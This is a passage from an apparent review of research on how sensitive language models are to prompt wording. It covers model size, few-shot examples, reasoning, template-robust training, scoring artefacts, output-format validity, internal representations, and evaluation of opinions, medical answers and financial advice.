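Zhuo and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more robust. Rabanser and colleagues also report that robustness generally improves with size, but they found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent, when given the same prompt repeatedly. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs.

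In Brittlebench, larger Qwen3 models were slightly less sensitive to noise. The worst loss from word-level noise was 9.3 points for the 4B model, 8.5 for the 8B model and 7.5 for the 32B model. Larger models did not consistently lose less from padding, and the 8B model lost more than twice as much as either of the others.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't consistently increase with size. On MMLU, the larger Gemma models even lost more points to synonyms:

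| Gemma 3 model | Accuracy with original wording | Points lost to synonyms | Loss as a share of the margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

A small model's accuracy has less room to fall, because it starts closer to the 25% that guessing among MMLU's four options would give. The last column therefore divides the loss by the accuracy above 25%. By this measure, the Gemma models are about equally sensitive. In the Qwen3 family, the figure is 24% for the 4B model and 16% for both the 30B and 235B models, so sensitivity fell with size, but most of the drop came between 4B and 30B.

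The studies therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. A larger model usually gives more correct answers under any wording, which is what most users care about. It may also lose a smaller share of its ability when the wording changes, but this depends on the model family and the kind of change.

### Few-shot examples

Zhuo and colleagues also found that adding few-shot examples to the prompt can reduce sensitivity. This makes sense because they mostly tested changes to the instructions, and the exact instruction matters less when examples already show the model what to do.

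Romanou and colleagues found less encouraging results. They tested the six open models with and without examples on four groups of changes and compared the worst losses. The worst loss was larger with examples in 15 of the 24 comparisons, smaller in 8 and the same in one. Typos lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 7.5 points without examples and by 18.3 with them. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points without examples and by 27.3 with them.

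For word-level noise, though, examples reduced the worst loss in four of the six models, including all three Llama models. The rankings were also more stable with examples. The correlation for typos rose from 0.82 to 0.95, and the lowest correlation with examples, for quotation marks and line breaks, was 0.74.

Examples seem most useful when the rest of the prompt doesn't make clear what the task is or how to answer. They can't restore a word that noise has made unreadable, and they make the prompt longer. A developer who relies on them would need to test the complete prompt, including the examples, with the kinds of variation real users produce.

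### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning might notice a misspelling and work out what the user meant. Romanou and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without written step-by-step reasoning, using prompts with typos, deleted small words and random gaps.

| | Accuracy, clean prompts | Accuracy, noisy prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
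| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The difference was statistically significant in a test with nearly 250,000 answers, but too small for most users to notice.

Reasoning made Claude more accurate both with and without noise, but it barely changed the proportional increase in errors that noise caused. Noise raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning, a 35% increase, and from 6.98% to 9.36% with reasoning, a 34% increase.

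These figures aren't comparable with those in the first table, where Claude's accuracy on clean prompts was 78.6%. The reasoning analysis left out every question for which the software couldn't find an answer in the model's text, which may explain part of the difference.

Noise also affected Claude's reasoning. GPT-5 rated the quality of that reasoning from 0 to 100 without seeing Claude's final answer. The ratings averaged about 89 for clean prompts and roughly two points lower for noisy ones, and correct answers tended to come with higher-rated reasoning. Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning helps mainly when the noise hasn't damaged it. The results are consistent with this, but a difficult question could also cause both poor reasoning and a wrong answer. GPT-5 also saw the correct answer, which may have influenced its ratings even though it was told to ignore whether Claude was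 right.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents built on reasoning models were generally more reliable than other agents, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The study's overall reliability score combines robustness with consistency and predictability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on prompt sensitivity.

### Training for stability

A developer can also train a model on many wordings of the same task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compares several ways to do this. Sadrieh trained four small and medium-sized models on 48 datasets, using human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets covering types of task that were not in the training data.

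During training, a program calculates gradients, which are how each parameter should change to make the correct answer more likely. Sadrieh calculated them separately for each template and found that they often conflict. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and the conflicts made the resulting update about a fifth smaller.

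The thesis proposes a method called Prompt-TIES, which resolves these conflicts in three steps:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradients to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining gradients and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the gradients with that sign and ignore the rest.

Suppose training on three templates would change one parameter by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5. Ordinary training would use the average, +0.1. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES drops the −0.5 and averages the other two, which gives +0.4. A second method, Prompt-DARE, differs only in the first step, where it drops gradients at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

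Sadrieh measured how much each item's score varied between templates. This is essentially V_prompt from the section on metrics, but it leaves out items the model never answered acceptably. The scores measure how closely the written answer matches the reference, up to a maximum of 100.

| Model | Variance: one template / several, shuffled / Prompt-TIES | Average score: one template / several, shuffled / Prompt-TIES |
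|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.149 / 0.114 / 0.067 | 48.1 / 52.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.133 / 0.124 / 0.056 | 52.1 / 54.8 / 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 / 0.031 / 0.026 | 63.8 / 65.8 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 / 0.033 / 0.034 | 58.5 / 59.9 / 55.0 |

On the two smallest models, Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% and 55% compared with shuffled training on several templates, and lowered the average score by 2.2 and 0.7 points. On the 8B models, the advantage mostly disappeared. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and suggests that resolving conflicts one parameter at a time doesn't work well with LoRA. The experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

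The result also depends on how the answers are scored. When Sadrieh instead scored each model on the option it gave the highest probability, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by only 8% on Llama 3.2 1B and 2% on Qwen3 0.6B. The method may therefore stabilise how the small models write their answers more than which option they favour.

Variance can also fall because a model is wrong more consistently. Sadrieh examined six items on which the ordinary model's answers had varied most. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer with every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. The variance measure would leave that item out, so a change from sometimes right to always wrong counts as an improvement in stability.

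Two older methods that penalise inconsistency were less dependable. One penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between templates. It gave the lowest variance of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but the highest on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made outputs more consistent for familiar tasks and templates, but not for new ones.

Shuffling several templates into the training data raised scores most dependably, by 1.4 to 4.1 points over using each dataset's first template. Adding more templates generally helped, with diminishing returns. Choosing a single good template was much harder, because the two models shared a best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

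Training on several templates takes more computation. Using five templates per item takes about five times as many training steps as using one. Prompt-TIES also has to store a separate set of gradients for each template, although several processors can share the load. One training run on several templates took six to ten hours, using one high-end Nvidia processor for the small models and four for the 8B models. The whole study used about 3,000 processor-hours. But once trained, the model takes no more computation to run than before, whereas a system that sends several wordings of every request and combines the answers has to process the extra wordings each time.

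Even after this training, the gap between the best and worst templates, averaged across all the methods, was 34% of the mean score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

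## Does the instability lie in the model or in the scoring?

When a reworded prompt lowers a model's score, either the model gave a worse answer or it gave the same answer in a form the scoring rule rejects. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rejected but correct answers account for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies.

They find high sensitivity puzzling because developers train chat models on instructions in many styles so that users don't have to follow a template. But many scoring rules are designed for answers in a particular form. One common rule for written answers counts the words they share with the reference answer, and it gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference is "50 years". If one template leads a model to spell out numbers and another leads it to use digits, the score changes even though the answer means the same thing.

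### Scoring rules against an LLM judge

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models, including Google's Gemma-2 9B, and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Three are multiple-choice and cover school science (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA) and graduate-level questions (GPQA Diamond). The other three ask for written answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), competition mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

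For multiple-choice questions, the scoring rule counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would have written. Alternatively, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question and used to check whether the model's response matched the reference answer.

Under the probability rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which can't be right, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can span at most about 2.5 points.

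Random guessing among four options would also score 25%, so with some templates the rule was probably not measuring Gemma-2's choice. Four of the 12 templates number the options from 1 to 4, and the others use letters. Five of the lettered templates require a word or phrase such as "The answer is" before the choice. A rule that checks whether "A", "B", "C" or "D" is the most probable next piece of text would fail on the numbered templates and might fail on those that require a phrase. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the figures. If the four numbered templates scored 25% and the other eight scored about 85%, the standard deviation would be 28 points.

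The judge also made the ranking of the models more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates.

| Benchmark | Scoring rule | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not available |
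| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | No rule available | Not applicable | 0.81 |

(The paper's text gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA under the scoring rule, but its table gives 0.59.)

The first two columns of figures can be compared fairly because they cover the same models. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, these are only the four open models, since the rule needs option probabilities. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation, partly because they tend to outrank the small open models under any template. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation among the four open models is only 0.50 even with the judge. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to just 0.8, so the templates still reordered these models considerably.

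The MATH result shows that a rule can work as well as a judge if it accepts different forms of the same answer. The MATH rule does this by simplifying expressions and checking whether they are mathematically equal. But the MATH templates also varied less than the others. They changed the few-shot examples and labels such as "Problem" and "Solution", so any scoring method had fewer chances to make a mistake.

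Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to see whether sensitivity had once been a real weakness that developers later fixed. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%. They conclude that the variability was always an artefact of the scoring. That seems too strong for this model, because a standard deviation of 1.8 points over 12 templates typically means a gap of about six points between the best and worst templates.

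Judges add some variation. Hua and colleagues rescored ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got nearly identical results for six of the seven models. For the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own. If the answers were the same, the difference came from the judges.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. Each judge used two equivalent instructions, with 20 trials each. The majority choice was the same under both instructions for eight questions with GPT-4o mini and seven with GPT-4.1 mini. Choosing between two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so Hua and colleagues' judge was probably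 steadier than these two. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges' own prompt sensitivity, uses five wordings of the instruction to choose between two responses.

### What people found in the same answers

Hua and colleagues checked the judge against human graders. For each benchmark, they sampled 50 questions and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. Three students who didn't know what the paper was about marked each answer against the reference, and the majority decided.

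The table shows how often a question had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. It also gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between templates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates | Fleiss' kappa | Implied brittleness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.77 | 22% |
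| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.67 | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 0.73 | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 0.79 | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 0.79 | 19% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from kappa. With right-or-wrong marks, an average accuracy of a and n templates:

```
kappa             = 1 − PSS / (2a(1 − a))
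brittleness share = (1 − kappa) × (n − 1)/n
```

Hua and colleagues take the high agreement as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This is a reasonable description for two people who use different templates. Kappa over all six benchmarks together is 0.81, and 2a(1 − a) can't exceed 0.5, so PSS is below 0.1 whatever the accuracy. Two templates picked at random would therefore give different results on fewer than one question in ten.

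But across all 12 templates, 27% of the questions got right answers with some templates and wrong answers with others. On ARC-Challenge, this happened with 7 of Gemma-2's 50 questions, even though its average on the full benchmark varied by only about half a point. As in the earlier four-item example, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Using the judge made the scores steady, but the individual answers varied more. When people do the marking, wording still accounts for a fifth to a third of the variance within each benchmark, close to the share Romanou and colleagues found for commercial models with harsher changes to the input.

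Part of this remaining variation may not be due to wording. Chance should account for little of it, because Hua and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable candidate. Some of the apparent changes on NarrativeQA are probably marking errors, since the three students who marked the answers disagreed fairly often (kappa was 0.69). Marking errors are unlikely to explain why results changed on almost half of the GPQA Diamond questions, where kappa among the students was 0.91. Those questions are very hard for a model of Gemma-2's size, and it may often have been guessing.

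Zhuo and colleagues also found sensitivity where the form of the answer should matter less. On MATH, they used a language model to extract the answers, and the tested models were still sensitive to the template. HumanEval is scored by running the program that the model wrote. On that benchmark, GPT-4o solved 80% of the problems on average with a PSS of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B solved 71% with a PSS of 0.07. GPT-4o often solved a difficult problem with some templates and failed with others, whereas Llama 3 70B tended to fail with all of them. These results don't rule out formatting as a cause, because stray text around a program can still make it fail.

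Hua and colleagues' conclusion also applies only to templates. They didn't misspell the questions or replace words in them, so their results don't contradict the losses from typos and synonyms described in the previous section.

### Correct answers that software can't use

An LLM judge that ignores formatting is suitable for evaluating a chatbot, because a person can understand "B", "(B)" or "I'd go with Mercury". If the answer goes to a program instead, the program may accept only one of these. A wrongly formatted answer is then a system failure, and the judge would miss it.

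Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured both separately. They asked eight open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, with three fields: the category, a supporting passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the item, and a list of three short phrases that indicate the category. Maiti and Chowdhury worded the instructions four ways and ran each version three times.

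Qwen2.5 7B chose the same category for 94% of the items under the original instructions and the first paraphrase. But the share of outputs that met the requirements for all three fields fell from 50.3% to 0.7%. Chance can't explain a fall of this size. Across three runs of the original instructions, 91% of the items kept the same status, valid or invalid.

In one example, Qwen correctly labelled a golf story "Sports" under both versions of the instructions. With the original, it put the three phrases inside square brackets, as JSON requires for a list, but with the paraphrase it left the brackets out, so a program could not read the reply. A judge that compared only the category with the reference would have marked both replies correct.

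However, two of the paraphrases may not be equivalent to the original. The original instructions require the three phrases to be "a list", and the second paraphrase keeps that word, but the first and third require only that the field contain three phrases. Qwen's valid outputs fell to 0.7% and 8.1% with those two, but rose to 58.0% with the second. A programmer could infer that a list was necessary, but the two paraphrases may still fail the criterion that a variant must keep the information needed for the answer.

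The missing word "list" doesn't explain the results for Llama 3 8B, because its share of valid outputs fell from 51.0% to 15.2% with the paraphrase that keeps the word and only to 44.7% with one that omits it. Other models were much steadier. Mistral 7B produced between 41% and 44% valid outputs with all four versions of the prompt, though that is too low for a program that needs every reply to be valid.

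Even these figures overstate how well the models followed the instructions, because an output could count as valid with extra text around the JSON, which the instructions forbid. With the original instructions, only 13.6% of Qwen's outputs contained only JSON. The experiment covers one simple task and small models, and Maiti and Chowdhury didn't test tools that repair faulty output. Still, it shows why an evaluator should report whether the answer is correct separately from whether its format is valid.

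### Confidence

If some of the instability is in the model, we should be able to find its source. Zhuo and colleagues compared sensitivity with confidence in three open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They measured confidence on each question as the probability of the model's most probable answer, averaged over 12 templates. The models were most confident on the questions where they were least sensitive to the prompt (lowest PSS).

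This makes sense because a small shift in probability can reverse a near tie but not a clear preference. The finding helps predict which answers will change, but it does not explain why the wording shifts the probabilities. It is also only a correlation from one dataset.

### How far apart equivalent prompts are inside a model

Liu and Chu, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the shift itself. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers called hidden states. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at the same layer, and let y be the next piece of text, such as the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

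```
log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)
|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ |gradient| × |h₁ − h₀|   (approximately)
```

The gradient describes how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state changes. The second line gives an upper bound on the effect of rewording. This bound is small if the two prompts have similar hidden states or if the gradient is small.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the bound low. By contrast, an image classifier brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to have a higher PSS.

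A high bound permits a large change in the output but doesn't imply one. If the gradient is (1, 0) and the hidden state moves by (0, 70), the bound is 70 but the predicted change is zero, because the movement is in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to the same length before measuring distances, but apparently not the language models' hidden states. The language models' distances may therefore grow partly because the numbers get larger in later layers. Liu and Chu also acknowledge that a straight-line approximation of such a complex function may introduce errors.

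To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the calculation. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. The typical difference in probability thus fell from about twelvefold to twofold.

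This is weaker evidence than it seems. After the replacement, the model continues its calculation from the second prompt's hidden state, so its output should move towards the second prompt's output whatever the two prompts contain. The same replacement between two unrelated questions would probably bring their outputs closer too, and testing this would be a useful control.

The paper also reports that, in most cases, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then paraphrases. The main text says that moving words has a larger effect than replacing them, but the appendix says the opposite.

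This account is also hard to use against Hua and colleagues because it explains changes in the probability of a particular next token, which they consider a poor measure of the model's answer. As with POSIX, a template that changes only the form of the reply can change this probability a lot. Liu and Chu found that, in most of the models, the template influenced the scores behind these probabilities more than the question did, as one would expect if the template largely determines the form of the reply.

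### Changes that don't reach the answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for instability even when the answer stays the same. They hide different combinations of words in a question and record how the score of the correct answer changes. An interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when certain words are present together. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in the idiom for a beginner, it is

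```
I = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)
```

Here v is the log odds that the model answers correctly. If the four scores are 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 1.7, so the combination accounts for 1.7 of the total effect of 2.0. A similar formula covers larger groups of words.

Qin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which animal does not lay eggs. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

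Their metric takes the strongest interactions under two templates and divides the difference between each interaction's two values by the average size of those values. The result is 0 if an interaction doesn't change and 2 if it reverses its sign. Across 50 open models and five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators, the averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. For a single interaction that keeps its sign, 1.27 means one value is about four and a half times the other.

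When the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. When the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions were still unstable, with a share of 60% to 80% in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues show. Models with lower scores on the metric gave the same answer more often across templates, so the metric is at least somewhat related to visible behaviour. Scores were also lower for larger models within a family, for models trained to follow instructions and for prompts with few-shot examples. The same held on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased prompts.

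Qin and colleagues support the method with a proof that the interactions always add up to the model's output, but the way they define interactions makes this true of any function, so it doesn't show that the model reasons in these units. The interactions can also change while the output stays the same, just as 3 + 2 and 6 − 1 both make 5. A question with most of its words hidden is unlike anything a user would send, so the model may respond to it erratically for reasons that don't affect normal use.

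The calculation also takes a lot of compute. The egg question and its options contain 13 words, which makes 8,192 combinations for each template. Evaluators would have more reason to run it if unstable interactions predicted which answers would change under new wordings. A direct test would take questions that a model answers consistently, write new variants of them, and check whether the questions with the least stable interactions fail first.

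### An experiment to separate the explanations

Hua and colleagues showed that a poor scoring rule can create a large spread between templates and scramble a ranking. Their human check also showed that some answers change regardless of how they are scored. The studies of models' internals show that wording shifts probabilities, but not how often this changes the answer a user gets.

*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) separates instability in the model from instability in the scoring for questions about images. It compares each benchmark's official score with one that an LLM judge has corrected for wrongly rejected answers. In one example, rewording the prompt lowered the official score by 6.7 points and the corrected score by 2.8. The model's answers therefore probably changed, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the scoring.

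A fuller experiment would go further in four steps:

1. Write several templates and several wordings of each question, and have people confirm that they are equivalent.
2. Send every variant at least five times, and store the complete outputs and the option probabilities.
3. Mark each attempt by option probability, by a text-matching rule, by an LLM judge and by people who can't see which variant produced it.
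4. Pass the same outputs to the program that would use them in a real product, and record which ones it can read.

Suppose two attempts with different wordings disagree on 20% of the items under the text-matching rule, but on 9% when people mark the same outputs. Suppose also that two attempts with identical wording disagree on 6% when people mark them. The rule would then account for 11 of the 20 points, chance for 6 and the wording for 3. If the wording's share were zero for both templates and reworded questions, Hua and colleagues' conclusion would extend far beyond templates. If it stayed well above zero, better scoring alone wouldn't remove the sensitivity.

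## How is sensitivity measured when there is no single right answer?

Most of the metrics described so far depend on marking each answer right or wrong. Nobody can do this for an opinion on whether university should be free, or for a recommendation to keep 60% of one's savings in stocks. An evaluator who wrote an answer key for the university question would only measure how often the model shares their opinion. Accuracy is also of little use for measuring a behavioural tendency, such as how readily a model refuses requests, because evaluators want to know how often the behaviour occurs.

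Evaluators therefore compare the outputs with one another. They use four main measures, and each can register a change that isn't instability:

| Output | Measure | What it can mistake for instability |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or choice | Agreement between answers to different wordings | A sensible answer to a paraphrase that asks something slightly different |
| Recommended amount | Average change in the amount | Run-to-run variation, or a justified response to new information |
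| Advice in free text | Similarity of meaning between the texts | A change of style or length that leaves the advice as it was |
| Behavioural tendency | Change in how often the behaviour occurs | A change in how the judge classifies the replies |

It is also harder to confirm that two prompts are equivalent. The earlier criterion was that a variant must keep the expected answer, which can't be checked when there is no single expected answer.

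### Opinions

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the two authors checked the paraphrases, and about 7% needed small corrections. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

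Two of the metrics describe how stable a model's answers are:

```
consistency rate = share of a question's paraphrases that get its
                   most common answer, averaged over questions
kappa            = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is how often a paraphrase gets the same answer as the original question, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance.

DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had consistency rates of about 90% to 91% and kappas of 0.64 to 0.67. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had lower consistency rates and kappas of only 0.31. All five are older models.

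A consistency rate of 91% means that 9% of answers differed from the majority answer to their question. With five paraphrases per question, that is an average of 0.45 differing answers per question. If no question had more than one, 45% of the questions were affected. Random answers can also score high. A model that chose "Yes" or "No" with equal probability would average 69% over five paraphrases. One that ignored the question and said "Yes" at random 90% of the time would average 90%, about the same as the best models in the study.

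Kappa would reveal the problem with that model, which would score about zero. But like the brittleness share, kappa can be misleading when one result dominates. A model that answers "Yes" to 95% of prompts and matches its original answer 93% of the time has a kappa of only 0.26. A model that answers "Yes" half the time and matches its original answer 83% of the time has a kappa of 0.66, even though it changes its answer more than twice as often.

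This may explain part of the gap in the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B gave matching answers on 92.9% of prompts, which would be likely if both nearly always said "Yes". The share of "Yes" answers from each model would show whether they did.

Claude agreed with the other models on only 33% to 48% of prompts, but it had the highest kappa of the five, so the disagreement isn't a sign of instability. Claude may hold different positions or choose "Neither" more often. Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that robustness to paraphrasing depends more on alignment and reasoning design than on size, but five models are too few to establish this, particularly when the sizes of four are undisclosed.

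Some of the changed answers may also be reasonable. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases is whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". A person who favours grants for poorer students but opposes free tuition could answer "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second without contradiction. Having a group of people answer the same sets of questions would give a useful baseline.

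The required answer format can hide instability too. An evaluator who allows only three answers, for example, won't see how often a model would otherwise refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compares prompts that insist on an answer with prompts that leave the model more freedom. When judging whether text was offensive, models tended to refuse more often with the looser prompts. With those prompts, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

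### Clinical answers

In principle, comparing meanings suits medical advice, because two replies can recommend the same treatment in different words. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used this approach on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. It reworded the questions either by replacing medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", or by changing the sentence structure.

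The table shows how many points each model lost. BERTScore and USE are programs that score how similar two texts are in meaning, here the model's response and the reference answer.

| Model | Valid responses: synonyms / structure | BERTScore: synonyms / structure | USE: synonyms / structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.1 / 5.0 | 3.0 / 4.9 | 3.8 / 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 / 4.6 | 3.8 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 2.8 |
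| ClinicalBERT | 2.8 / 5.8 | 2.3 / 5.0 | 3.7 / 4.5 |
| BioLlama3 | 3.0 / 5.8 | 2.6 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 8.0 |
| BioBERT | 2.4 / 4.7 | 3.0 / 5.4 | 5.1 / 8.0 |

Restructuring the prompt reduced the share of valid responses more than substituting synonyms did in all five models. In one example, a model diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease under the original prompt, but with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) after the sentences were restructured. With synonyms, the model gave the correct diagnosis but didn't follow the required format.

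Alkaeed concludes that models often "break down" when the structure changes, which is strong wording for losses of about five points. The measurements are also weak evidence. It isn't clear whether a "valid" response had to be correct. The paper reports a sample of 100 questions per condition, but 100 single answers can't produce a rate such as 99.23%. Not all the synonyms were equivalent. For example, "stethoscope" replaced "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body. The models are also old, and ClinicalBERT and BioBERT were designed to analyse text rather than write replies.

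The two similarity programs gave conflicting results for GPT-3.5. Changes of structure affected it more than synonyms according to BERTScore, but less according to USE. Alkaeed also calls BioLlama3 the most robust model. Its similarity scores started high, which is different from being robust, and they fell at least as much as most other models' when the structure changed.

A direct test of stability would compare the responses to the two prompts with each other rather than with a reference, because two different wrong answers can be equally far from a reference. But similarity scores can miss an added "not", and Alkaeed acknowledges that they can also miss a time limit or the stage of a disease. It seems safer to extract the decision from each response, such as whether to see a doctor today, and count how often it changes.

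### When the client's answer changes

A change in advice is not a fault if the information behind it has changed. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model recommended what percentage of a client's financial assets to hold in stocks.

The clients were 800 real American households from a survey that had asked the same person in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. Bakshi and colleagues kept the age, income, wealth and other facts at their 2007 values and changed only the answer to that question. Their main measure, the swing, is the average absolute difference between a household's two recommendations.

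The average swing was 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model, including households that gave the same answer both times. Among households whose answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending the same prompt twice moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance explains little of the swing.

This experiment measures how recommendations respond to a client's answer about risk, not prompt sensitivity. Bakshi and colleagues also tried three rewordings, including one in which the client speaks in the first person. These changed the swing by −1.4 to +2.5 points. The response to the risk answer was therefore stable across wordings, but the advice itself may not have been. If a rewording lowered a client's two recommendations from 60% and 40% to 50% and 30%, the swing would still be 20 points. To measure sensitivity to wording, an evaluator would have to compare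 recommendations across wordings for the same client with the same answer.

It is hard to decide what counts as new information when prompts come from ordinary users. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied the financial advice that language models give in response to prompts from different people. Stanford GSB, where de Silva works, reports that men were more likely to use words such as "portfolio" and "crypto", and that the models responded with more aggressive investment advice. A human adviser might also treat those words as a sign of experience or a taste for risk. But word choice can't explain the whole difference, because the models recommended less stock to women even when the prompts were identical.

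### How much should advice respond to an unreliable answer?

People don't answer questions about risk very consistently. In the survey, 41% chose a different answer two years later, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. An adviser has to consider the answer to respect the client's wishes, but following it exactly would let a passing mood determine the portfolio.

Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from classical test theory, the statistical study of unreliable measurements, to find a middle course. It combines the client's answer with a prediction based on age, income and other facts:

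```
estimated attitude = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction)
λ                  = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)
```

The reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. Its estimate is the correlation of 0.47. R², the share of the variation that the other facts predict, was 0.21. Together, these values give a λ of 0.33. If the facts predict an answer of 2 on the four-level scale and the client chooses 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is 2.33.

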